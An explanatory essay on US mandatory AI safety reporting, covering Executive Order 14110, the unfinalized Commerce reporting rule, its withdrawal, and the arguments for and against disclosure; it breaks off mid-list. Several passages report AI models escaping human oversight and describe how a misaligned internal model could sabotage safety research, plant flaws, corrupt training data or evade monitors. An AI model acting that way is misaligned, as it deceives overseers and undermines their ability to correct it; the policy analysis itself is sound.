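# Mandatory AI safety reporting and the shift to accelerating development: what is gained, what is lost, and who bears the risk

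## What AI developers had to report, and how the requirement ended

Mandatory AI safety reporting is a legal duty on companies that build AI systems to tell a government what they are training, how they protect their models from theft, and what their own safety tests found. The United States had such a duty at the federal level for about a year. President Joe Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (the 2023 order). It applied to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time (frontier models). President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and turned federal policy toward faster development.

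Strictly speaking, reporting means giving information to a government body, which usually keeps it confidential. Public disclosure means publishing information for anyone to read. In AI, its most common form is the system card, a document that a developer releases with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A company can do either without the other. If it answers an agency's questions in detail but publishes nothing, officials can prepare for a danger that outside researchers cannot check. Officials know only what any reader knows if the company publishes a long system card and sends the government nothing more. The federal rule required confidential reporting, whereas California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication.

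The 2023 order required companies to report the results of safety tests but did not require them to run any. Commentators tended not to separate the two duties. Lawyers writing in Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) and scholars at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, both wrote of the order's "testing and reporting requirements". Much AI safety testing takes the form of red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to learn how it does so. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: helping people outside governments to get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company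 that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject and broke no rule. Biden did tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the guidance, so the White House plainly hoped for more and better tests.

Neither section 4.2 of the order, which contained the reporting duty, nor the regulation that followed let officials block a model's release or required developers to wait until the government had given its opinion of their answers.

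### Section 4.2 and the Defense Production Act

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Commerce Department later reprinted the full definition in the Federal Register (2024). It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and worked across many kinds of task. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easily modified to do so. Examples included models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that find and exploit software weaknesses automatically, or that escape human control by deceiving people. A model with such abilities met the definition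 even if its safeguards reliably prevented people from using them.

Those abilities are hard to measure in a model that does not exist yet, and the order used computing power as a provisional threshold for reporting. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters and their locations, even if they trained no models themselves.

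A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies by executive order, and Congress had passed no law requiring safety reports from AI developers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. Most of it, as Covington explained, concerns speeding up and expanding supplies, but one section lets the President demand information. Under that section the government may require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Willful refusal is a crime. Presidents had long since delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which uses it through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau also runs export controls and routinely surveys defense-related industries.

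Because the Act is about defense, the Bureau tied each request to the needs of the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. It wanted to know how many firms could build such models so that it could judge whether to stimulate more development, a purpose that later advocates of acceleration would have little reason to oppose. It wanted test results because the government could not use unreliable products where a mistake might kill someone, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military depended on. It also wanted to learn of dangerous capabilities in time to prepare for adversaries who used them. The Mercatus Center contrasted this statute with the order, which grew out of worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and lost jobs. The regulation barely mentions those worries, though it includes discriminatory outputs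 as an example in its definition of red-teaming.

### What the Commerce rule would have required

On September 9, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposal to collect this information regularly (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The proposal, called the Commerce rule, was never finalized.

A company would have had to report if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it built or otherwise acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and links of more than 300 gigabits a second between its machines. (The 2023 order had set the networking figure at 100.) Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the 10^20 limit would reach the training threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training never achieves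 the theoretical maximum, so it would take longer, but a company that owned such a cluster could have trained a reportable model within weeks.

These thresholds were high in September 2024. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, all of them rich technology firms, and acknowledged that the training threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use". It was writing the rule for the next generation of models. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. The requirement applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese laboratory training its models in China therefore did not have to report.

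Companies over either threshold were to email the Bureau each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, with a list of the qualifying activities they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions. A company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up points. A company with nothing more to list still had to confirm this for seven further quarters.

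A developer planning to begin a large training run on September 1, 2025 would have had to file its notice by April 15, because that notice covered plans up to October 15. If the Bureau had sent questions on May 1, the answers would have been due on May 31, so officials would have known how the company meant to protect the model from theft three months before training began. Test results would have come in a later round, once there was a model to test. The rule did not separately require developers to report dangers immediately, so the rule would have let a developer that discovered a dangerous capability a week after sending its answers wait until the next quarter to report it.

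The Bureau's questions had to cover four subjects:

- current or planned work on training dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the file of learned numbers, which anyone with a copy can run), and how they guard them;
- the results of red-team tests, with whatever the company did to reduce the dangers those tests exposed;
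- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The Bureau added the catch-all at the end. The preamble to the rule attributes all four subjects to section 4.2, but the order as the White House published it lists only the first three for developers. The addition matters more than its vague wording suggests. Without it, developers would have had no obvious place in their answers to report a flaw that a customer found by chance or an accident in ordinary use, since neither is a red-team result.

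The government would have kept this information confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing what companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The Bureau called the material "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on collecting and storing it. This caution was reasonable because the reports would have described how the country's leading developers protected their models.

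The government collected much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued one mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau called this a "pilot survey" when it announced the rule. Companies that had answered it in full would have had to report only changes and additions from then on. The Act's confidentiality provision also covers the survey, so outsiders cannot tell how candid the answers were or how officials interpreted them.

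### How the requirement ended

The comment period on the Commerce rule closed on October 11, 2024, and the Biden administration left office without finalizing it. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order was expected. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, noted the next day that the revocation kept a campaign promise and that the Republican platform had called for accelerating AI research and deployment. He also expected any replacement to leave out Biden's safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias (Frazier, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, 2025).

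According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), the revocation immediately halted the main safety and transparency requirements for developers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that both the rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results stopped on January 20. Work that agencies had already finished was likely to stand unless they replaced it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the IAPP that the industry had long argued that companies could adopt many governance principles voluntarily. He said the country was now in "a live experiment to see if this is true".

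Trump could end the reporting requirement with one signature because Biden had imposed it by executive order. Congress did not have to vote, and there was no final regulation to repeal because the Commerce rule was still a proposal. Trump withdrew the instruction to demand reports from AI developers, but the Defense Production Act did not change, so the government still has the power to demand them.

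Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy, told officials to find and undo measures under the 2023 order that conflicted with it, and called for an action plan within 180 days. The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership. Neither the order nor the plan ended the reporting duty, which had ended six months before the plan was released, but they left the remaining proposal without support in the executive branch.

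The proposal formally remained pending for a time. It was listed as 0694-AJ55 in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide register of rules that federal agencies are working on, published twice a year. Freddy Brewster of The Lever, an investigative news outlet, found that the administration formally withdrew the rule in December 2025. Brewster cited the register entry as evidence, according to Alexander Willis's Raw Story article *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 is consistent with a withdrawal but doesn't confirm it. The statement omits the reporting rule, and the Bureau's only AI item in it is a rule on export controls. But it covers only the most important planned actions, so it might have left out a dormant proposal anyway.

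The same month, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order against what the White House called an inconsistent and costly patchwork of state laws. Section 6 tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. So the administration had not ruled out a federal standard, at least as a way to displace the states' own.

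The Lever's report drew attention chiefly because Brewster described these events alongside a series of donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising committee. Shortly before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave $5 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have invested in OpenAI, gave next. Raw Story puts their combined gift at $9 million in March 2025, while The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* reports that they gave $500,000 each in February and another $5 million in March. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, gave $5 million in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in September, less than three months before the withdrawal.

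That sequence does not prove that the money caused the withdrawal, and some of it is evidence against that. The duty to report ended on January 20, 2025, as Trump had promised during the campaign, and of the gifts above, only the one from Tools for Humanity came earlier. When the Brockmans gave their $25 million, only a proposal remained to be withdrawn, and nobody was pursuing it. Donations during the campaign give more reason for suspicion. The Next Web (2026) describes a wave of donations before Trump's second term from Silicon Valley billionaires who warned that Biden's AI safety policies would crush American innovation. Even so, donors often back a candidate who already agrees with them. Brewster's description of the rule could also mislead. He wrote that officials wanted it to prevent "dangerous accidents" that "could result in injury or even loss of life". Both phrases appear in the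 Federal Register, but in a passage about whether the government could rely on AI in defense products, not about danger to the public at large.

When federal officials next sought regular access to unreleased models, in June 2026, they asked developers to volunteer. Three camps disagree about whether the law should compel developers instead. Supporters of mandatory disclosure want a statute that requires frontier developers to hand over or publish what they know about the dangers of their models. Supporters of faster development think such mandates slow a technology the country needs and do little for safety. Others accept that developers need an outside check but doubt that disclosure provides one, and prefer independent audits, legal liability for harm, or licenses.

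## The case for mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure start from a gap in knowledge between the companies that build frontier models and everyone else. They rarely set their argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers know things about their models that nobody outside the company can observe.
2. Outsiders need some of that knowledge to protect themselves and to make good rules.
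3. Developers have reasons to withhold it, even if they care about safety.
4. A company that discloses alone pays a price for its candor, and a duty that binds every developer removes that price.
5. Therefore the law should require every frontier developer to disclose what it knows about the dangers of its models.

### The information gap

Anyone can try out a released model, but only its developer knows which tests it ran, what its monitoring detected and what went wrong in unreleased versions. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm but, according to the lawsuit that followed, took no further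 action. The public learned this only because the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the information. In another case, a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them.

Both cases concern harm to children, whereas the 2023 order dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody knows how many other cases no lawsuit or leak has exposed. The complaint about the most advanced models is broader. On September 16, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to Senate leaders. The coalition argued that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what these models can do or whether companies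 keep their own safety commitments. It also accused companies of not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

With mandatory disclosure, parents could compare chatbots before letting a child use one, and courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the company took too little care, which is difficult without knowing what care its rivals take. Burtell and Mahmood think this legal use may matter more than consumer choice, because companies that expect the comparison will invest in safeguards beforehand.

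The security argument behind the Commerce rule depends on officials learning what a model can do early enough to prepare for adversaries who use it, whether or not consumers read the disclosures. Burtell and Mahmood describe an example of the danger from September 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, in a campaign against about 30 organizations. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, and people made only four to six key decisions. However, Anthropic disclosed the episode without being legally required to.

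Companies often have good reasons to stay silent. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that disclosure can reveal research strategy to competitors, expose working methods, and attract criticism or regulatory attention. Burtell and Mahmood's legal argument implies that publishing test results also gives evidence to anyone who later sues the company.

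Suppose two developers discover that their models can be manipulated into helping with the same kind of cyberattack, but only one publishes the finding. Customers and reporters then know about only that company's flaw, so the other company looks safer. If the law requires both to publish, that advantage disappears, and customers can compare how well each company fixed the problem.

A duty to disclose removes only the disadvantage of disclosing when a competitor does not. Both companies can still be sued, and neither is protected from a foreign rival outside the law's reach. A company can also still avoid bad news by testing less, which was already a weakness of the 2023 order. Burtell and Mahmood's proposal has the same weakness, because its safety plans would list the risks, "if any", that a developer has identified.

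The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would require developers to test their most powerful models and publish the results, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic may support such a law because a company that already publishes a good deal gains when its rivals have to do the same. It may have other motives too, because the draft would override some state laws, including California's. How much developers would disclose voluntarily is a separate dispute.

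### The evidence dilemma

Supporters cite what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma in reply to people who accept these arguments but want to wait until regulators know which rules work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while governments that delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. A legislature that required a particular safeguard today might find next year that attackers had learned to defeat it, while companies were still legally bound to maintain it. If the legislature waited for an accident to show which safeguard was needed, the rule would come too late for the people harmed.

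A disclosure law lets lawmakers act without choosing which safeguards to require. Companies report what they do and how well it works, and lawmakers use that information to write better rules later. This idea comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. The report endorsed no particular bill. It found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, meaning that companies had not settled on common norms about what to publish, and identified gaps in what outsiders knew about training data, security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

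Bommasani and colleagues also argued that policymakers should consider evidence beyond harms that have already happened. The science of evaluating AI is too young to offer evidence as dependable as medicine's randomized trials, so they accepted a wider range, including simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. They also recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce some of the information that later rules will need. One example is adverse event reporting, in which the government collects accounts of harm after a product is in use. No safety policy prevents every accident, and the reports might reveal problems that existing agencies already have the power to address.

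This approach reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Lawmakers still have to decide early which companies to cover and what to ask them, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices can shape policy for a long time. The usual threshold of 10^26 training operations shows the difficulty. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law aimed at a few large companies could soon cover many more. Collecting evidence also doesn't by itself prevent harm in the meantime.

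Another difficulty is that the companies produce the evidence about themselves. The California report's answer was "trust but verify", which meant letting companies apply their expertise while protecting whistleblowers and the outside researchers who test their claims. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to put this approach into law. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report.

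### Support in both parties

Although Trump withdrew the federal duty, many conservatives support some form of disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* recommends transparency as having less downside than other regulation, though it would accept voluntary commitments as well as law. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in Trump's White House and later joined OpenAI, wrote that some people in and around the administration had mistakenly treated state transparency laws as a greater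 threat than catastrophic AI risk.

Republicans have also sponsored bills. In March 2026 Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and two Democrats introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers must tell the agency and what they must tell the public, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. In July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom Trump has endorsed several times, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their earlier draft combined transparency about cybersecurity risks with independent audits and incident reports, and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. In September two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed the AI Systems Transparency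 Act, which would make companies disclose what data their models collect and how they prevent misuse, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

Congress had passed none of these by mid-October 2026. The states moved faster, and the Illinois House approved that state's frontier AI law unanimously. Voters seem to lean the same way. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that almost 80% of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. That figure is about safety rules in general, so it is only indirect evidence of support for disclosure.

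Supporters want disclosure for different reasons. Burtell and Mahmood worry about political bias, and cite a study in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on a set of political tests. They want companies to publish their models' values, but don't want the government to choose those values. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat behind Lawler's bill, worries about biased models turning people down for housing or loans. Supporters also disagree about what should follow disclosure. The Foundation for American Innovation favors transparency partly because it is milder than other regulation, whereas the coalition that wrote to the Senate said transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

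### Models inside companies

Most of these proposals concern models that customers can use, but advocates increasingly want to know about the models that developers use internally. Charnock and colleagues studied models that companies use for AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining their core systems. Customers might not see an accident involving one of these models. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could distort safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or corrupt its successors' training data. California's law and a European code of practice touch on internal use, but neither specifies what companies should disclose about it. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information to disclose.

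Under capabilities, each company would report how its internal models score on a few public tests of research and programming skill, how they differ from its public models, and what share of its computing power they use. Outsiders could then judge how fast a company was advancing before it released anything. But news that one company had moved a lot of computing power to internal research might push its rivals to speed up too. The scores may also become less useful, because the strongest models are close to the maximum on some of these tests.

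**Usage** covers the tasks that companies give the models, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. Outsiders could use these facts to estimate how much damage an internal accident might do, but competitors could also use them to learn how a company organizes its research.

**Safety mitigations** are the safeguards around the models. Companies would describe how they monitor the models and say whether they had tried to make a model deceive its monitors. This would give outsiders some assurance that the safeguards work, but too much detail might help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them.

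Governance means the company's own rules: which uses it forbids, which employees have access, how it responds to worrying behavior and how often it reviews its practices. Publishing these rules lets outsiders check the company's later conduct against them. But a detailed account of who has access could show a thief whom to target.

Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. They note that Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from one model, without revealing how staff used it. They acknowledge that confidentiality doesn't help a company that wants to avoid scrutiny by regulators, but reply that developers benefit from finding problems before they become serious incidents. However, a developer can look for problems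 without telling anyone, so this benefit gives companies little reason to report voluntarily.

Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on the use of AI to build AI. In August, it set out the main requirements of its proposed framework in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would file quarterly disclosures with figures that an auditor could check and a description of how far people still oversee automated research. They would report any material change within four business days, a deadline with no equivalent in the Commerce rule. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

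This subject is singled out because officials write standards for the models they know about. If AI makes research much faster, new models could outpace those standards between reviews, and only the developers would know. Experts disagree about how close this is. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes some observers who see the beginning of a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace, and others who see ordinary software tools in work that people still direct. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, from June 2026, reports "early signs" of such self-improvement. Regular figures from several companies would help to settle the question.

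### Who would read the reports

All these proposals assume that someone will read the reports and act on them, which Ball gave reasons to doubt in June 2026. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI, and wrote that senior officials had fired a newly hired head of CAISI, the government's model-testing body, within days. Much of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. A quarterly report to an office in that condition would achieve very little.

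Advocates reply that the government should build the capacity, and that reporting is one way to build it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it arrives to start. In their view, officials learn to collect and analyze sensitive information by doing it. This is plausible, but it depends on Congress or the White House hiring the officials.

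Advocates also expect people outside government to read what companies publish. Burtell and Mahmood imagine child safety groups turning technical results into advice for parents, as they do with movie ratings, and lawyers using the same results in court. But these groups could only review public disclosures. The most sensitive details about internal models would go to regulators in confidence, so if officials didn't read those reports, no one else outside the companies could.

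## The case for faster development without reporting mandates

Opponents of reporting mandates can accept that developers know more about their models than officials do and still think that forcing companies to share this knowledge isn't worth the burden. They expect the country to gain more if companies build quickly. Trump made this view federal policy in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order attributed American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit", and described some existing AI policies as "barriers" to innovation. The Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then the venture capitalist David Sacks, was one of three officials in charge of reviewing measures under the 2023 order.

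The White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). In its December 2025 order against state laws, it called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned of "bureaucratic micro-management of crucial technologies" during a race with China, as quoted by Americans for Prosperity. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, later praised the AI Action Plan for rejecting "heavy-handed, top-down mandates" and contrasted the plan with the European Union's AI Act.

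Some of this criticism concerns the size of the 2023 order more than the reporting duty. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, counted 136 requirements in the order, according to The Washington Times (2024). Federal agencies had to carry out much of the work these involved. Section 4.2 required developers only to provide information, so "paralyze" is a strong word for that part.

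### What delay costs

People who want faster development think that delay harms people who can't be identified. Suppose AI would help researchers find a drug that prevents 1,200 deaths a year. If a rule delayed the drug by three months, 300 people would die whom the drug would have saved, and no inquiry would count them. Lost productivity is just as hard to see. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps the people who repair those flaws, so delaying the model also delays repairs.

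Two days after Biden signed the 2023 order, the law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2023) argued that work such as using AI to diagnose brain tumors from scans and to research new materials needs openness more than secrecy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, welcomed the order's revocation because most problems in AI "require an ability to innovate faster".

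The arithmetic is right, but it counts against reporting only if reporting causes delay. The Commerce rule would not have made anyone wait for approval. The blog expressed concern about pressure to guard model weights and avoid open-source release, but under section 4.2 companies only had to report how they guarded their weights, and the section did not require them to do so. Any delay would have come from staff time or from companies becoming more cautious once officials were asking questions. A serious accident could also slow development by frightening customers or provoking harsher laws.

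Opponents of mandates add that ordinary law already punishes harm and deception. A company that lies about its product can face a fraud case, and people injured by the product can sue. The national framework that the White House (2026) sent to Congress in March relies on existing law. It advises against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, prefers existing agencies with expertise in their sectors, and would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

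However, these laws mostly operate after someone is hurt, and the injured person needs evidence. In the Raine case, the evidence about flagged messages came out only because of a lawsuit. The same framework would also limit ordinary law by stopping states from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. If a criminal used a known jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) to plan a cyberattack, a state could prosecute the criminal but might be unable to penalize a developer that had known about the jailbreak and kept quiet.

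In the framework, the administration accepted part of the case for reporting, agreeing that officials need some knowledge of what frontier models do. But it wanted them to get that knowledge by asking developers. The framework calls on Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand what the models do, "including through consultation with frontier AI model developers".

### Rules that go out of date

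In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the Commerce rule's use of computing power to decide who must report. That criterion is the part of the rule most likely to become outdated, because computing power is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and the relation between them changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

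A fixed computing threshold for reporting misses some dangerous models and catches more harmless ones over time. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024 is over the threshold of 10^26. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an equally dangerous model takes 0.8 × 10^26 operations a year later, and its developer has nothing to report. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so ordinary models start to exceed the threshold.

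The Commerce Department replies that it never meant the number to stay fixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) provided for updating the thresholds as the technology changed. The proposal itself tripled the networking figure for computing clusters, less than eleven months after Biden signed the 2023 order. That is quick for a federal agency but slow compared with the pace of AI, and the new figure never took effect.

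An outdated reporting threshold also does less damage than a legal duty to maintain an outdated safeguard, because officials miss some information and receive some they don't need. The Bureau could have changed its questions each quarter without amending the rule. The risk that thresholds become outdated is a weak reason to collect nothing, and a better response is to revise them often or define covered companies in some other way.

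### Who can afford the paperwork

A report takes roughly as much work for a company with 50 employees as for one with 50,000, so each employee's share is far larger at the small company. Opponents conclude that mandates protect the largest developers from competition. At a House hearing in March 2024, one witness predicted that growing companies would wonder whether to "limit ourselves artificially" to stay below the reporting threshold, according to the House Oversight Committee.

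The usual way to spare small companies the burden of reporting is to exempt them, as California has done in other disclosure laws. Its law on social media reports left out companies with revenue under $100 million, and its emissions law covers only those above $1 billion. The Commerce rule used training size instead, which had a similar effect. The Bureau's estimates work out to a few hundred hours of paperwork a year for each company, and a developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations is unlikely to abandon the model to avoid that paperwork. The incentive to stay small would be much stronger if the duties included expensive audits, or if cheaper computing brought startups over an old threshold.

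Most trade associations for large companies asked for a lighter version of the reporting rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual instead of quarterly reports, and SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, accepted the rule's aim but also objected to quarterly reporting. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) opens with appreciation for the Bureau's work. The demand to withdraw the rule altogether came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group that develops no models. None of this looks like an industry trying to shut out rivals, since one might expect such an industry to welcome the rule. Anthropic's draft federal law, however, is closer to what opponents would predict, because it would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

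### Trade secrets and security details

A report on a frontier model could reveal its developer's methods to competitors and the location of its weights to thieves. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation warned that the Commerce rule threatened proprietary information, and the Chamber of Commerce asked the Bureau to keep the reports confidential and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Even if officials never published anything, an agency holding the security arrangements of every leading developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The danger from leaks is greater when the reports describe vulnerabilities.

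Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, so xAI argued that California was taking its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

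The law requires less than this suggests. A developer must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of its datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected them. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the required disclosure to an ingredient label, because the law does not demand source code or model weights. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), and the trade-secret claim failed at that stage because it lacked specifics (PPC Land, 2026). A company that could show exactly which secret a summary would reveal might do better.

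Whitmer and Rashkovich also point out that food, drug and car manufacturers fought disclosure laws that later made their products safer. That history is a reason to be skeptical of such objections, but it doesn't answer the security worry. A car maker's safety report wouldn't help anyone steal its factory, whereas a description of how an AI company stores its weights could help someone copy the whole product. The better reply is what Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models, that companies publish summaries and report the sensitive details in confidence. Officials would then have to show that they can protect those details.

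### A law made for military supply

The legal objection to section 4.2 is that Biden used the wrong statute, the Defense Production Act. According to an opinion article in The Hill, earlier presidents used the act to make producers fill government orders first, or to offer loans and purchase commitments that would increase production. Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, asked what companies' test results had to do with defense production. According to the House record, she said that the country was not at war and that the new powers had "no logical sunset". The month before, twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that the reporting regime had no legal basis.

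Huddleston (2024), a technology policy fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, also argued that even people who liked Biden's aims had reason for concern. Congress finds it hard to take back a power once a president has claimed it, and a later president with different views can use it too, as Trump now can.

The reply rests on the Act's separate section on collecting information. The Bureau routinely surveyed industry and had recently surveyed semiconductor companies, according to the law firm Steptoe. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) read the public comments on the Commerce rule and judged a court challenge unlikely. The proposal ended before any court ruled on it.

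Both sides have a point, depending on the question the Bureau asked. Questions about computing clusters and the theft of weights resemble those in an ordinary survey of a strategic industry. Questions about a model's reliability are also linked to defense, because the military might buy the model. The catch-all question about other safety information is harder to justify, since it could cover almost any harm to the public.

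This objection would no longer apply if Congress passed a reporting statute. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, called policy "by executive fiat" bad policy, and agreed at the hearing that Congress was better suited to regulate AI. State laws such as SB 53 don't rely on the Act either. The objection supports Trump's decision to revoke the order in January 2025, but it gives no reason to oppose the bills now before Congress.

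### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. A court then has to decide how closely to examine the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling interest and must tailor the law narrowly to it. Courts start here when a law dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive.
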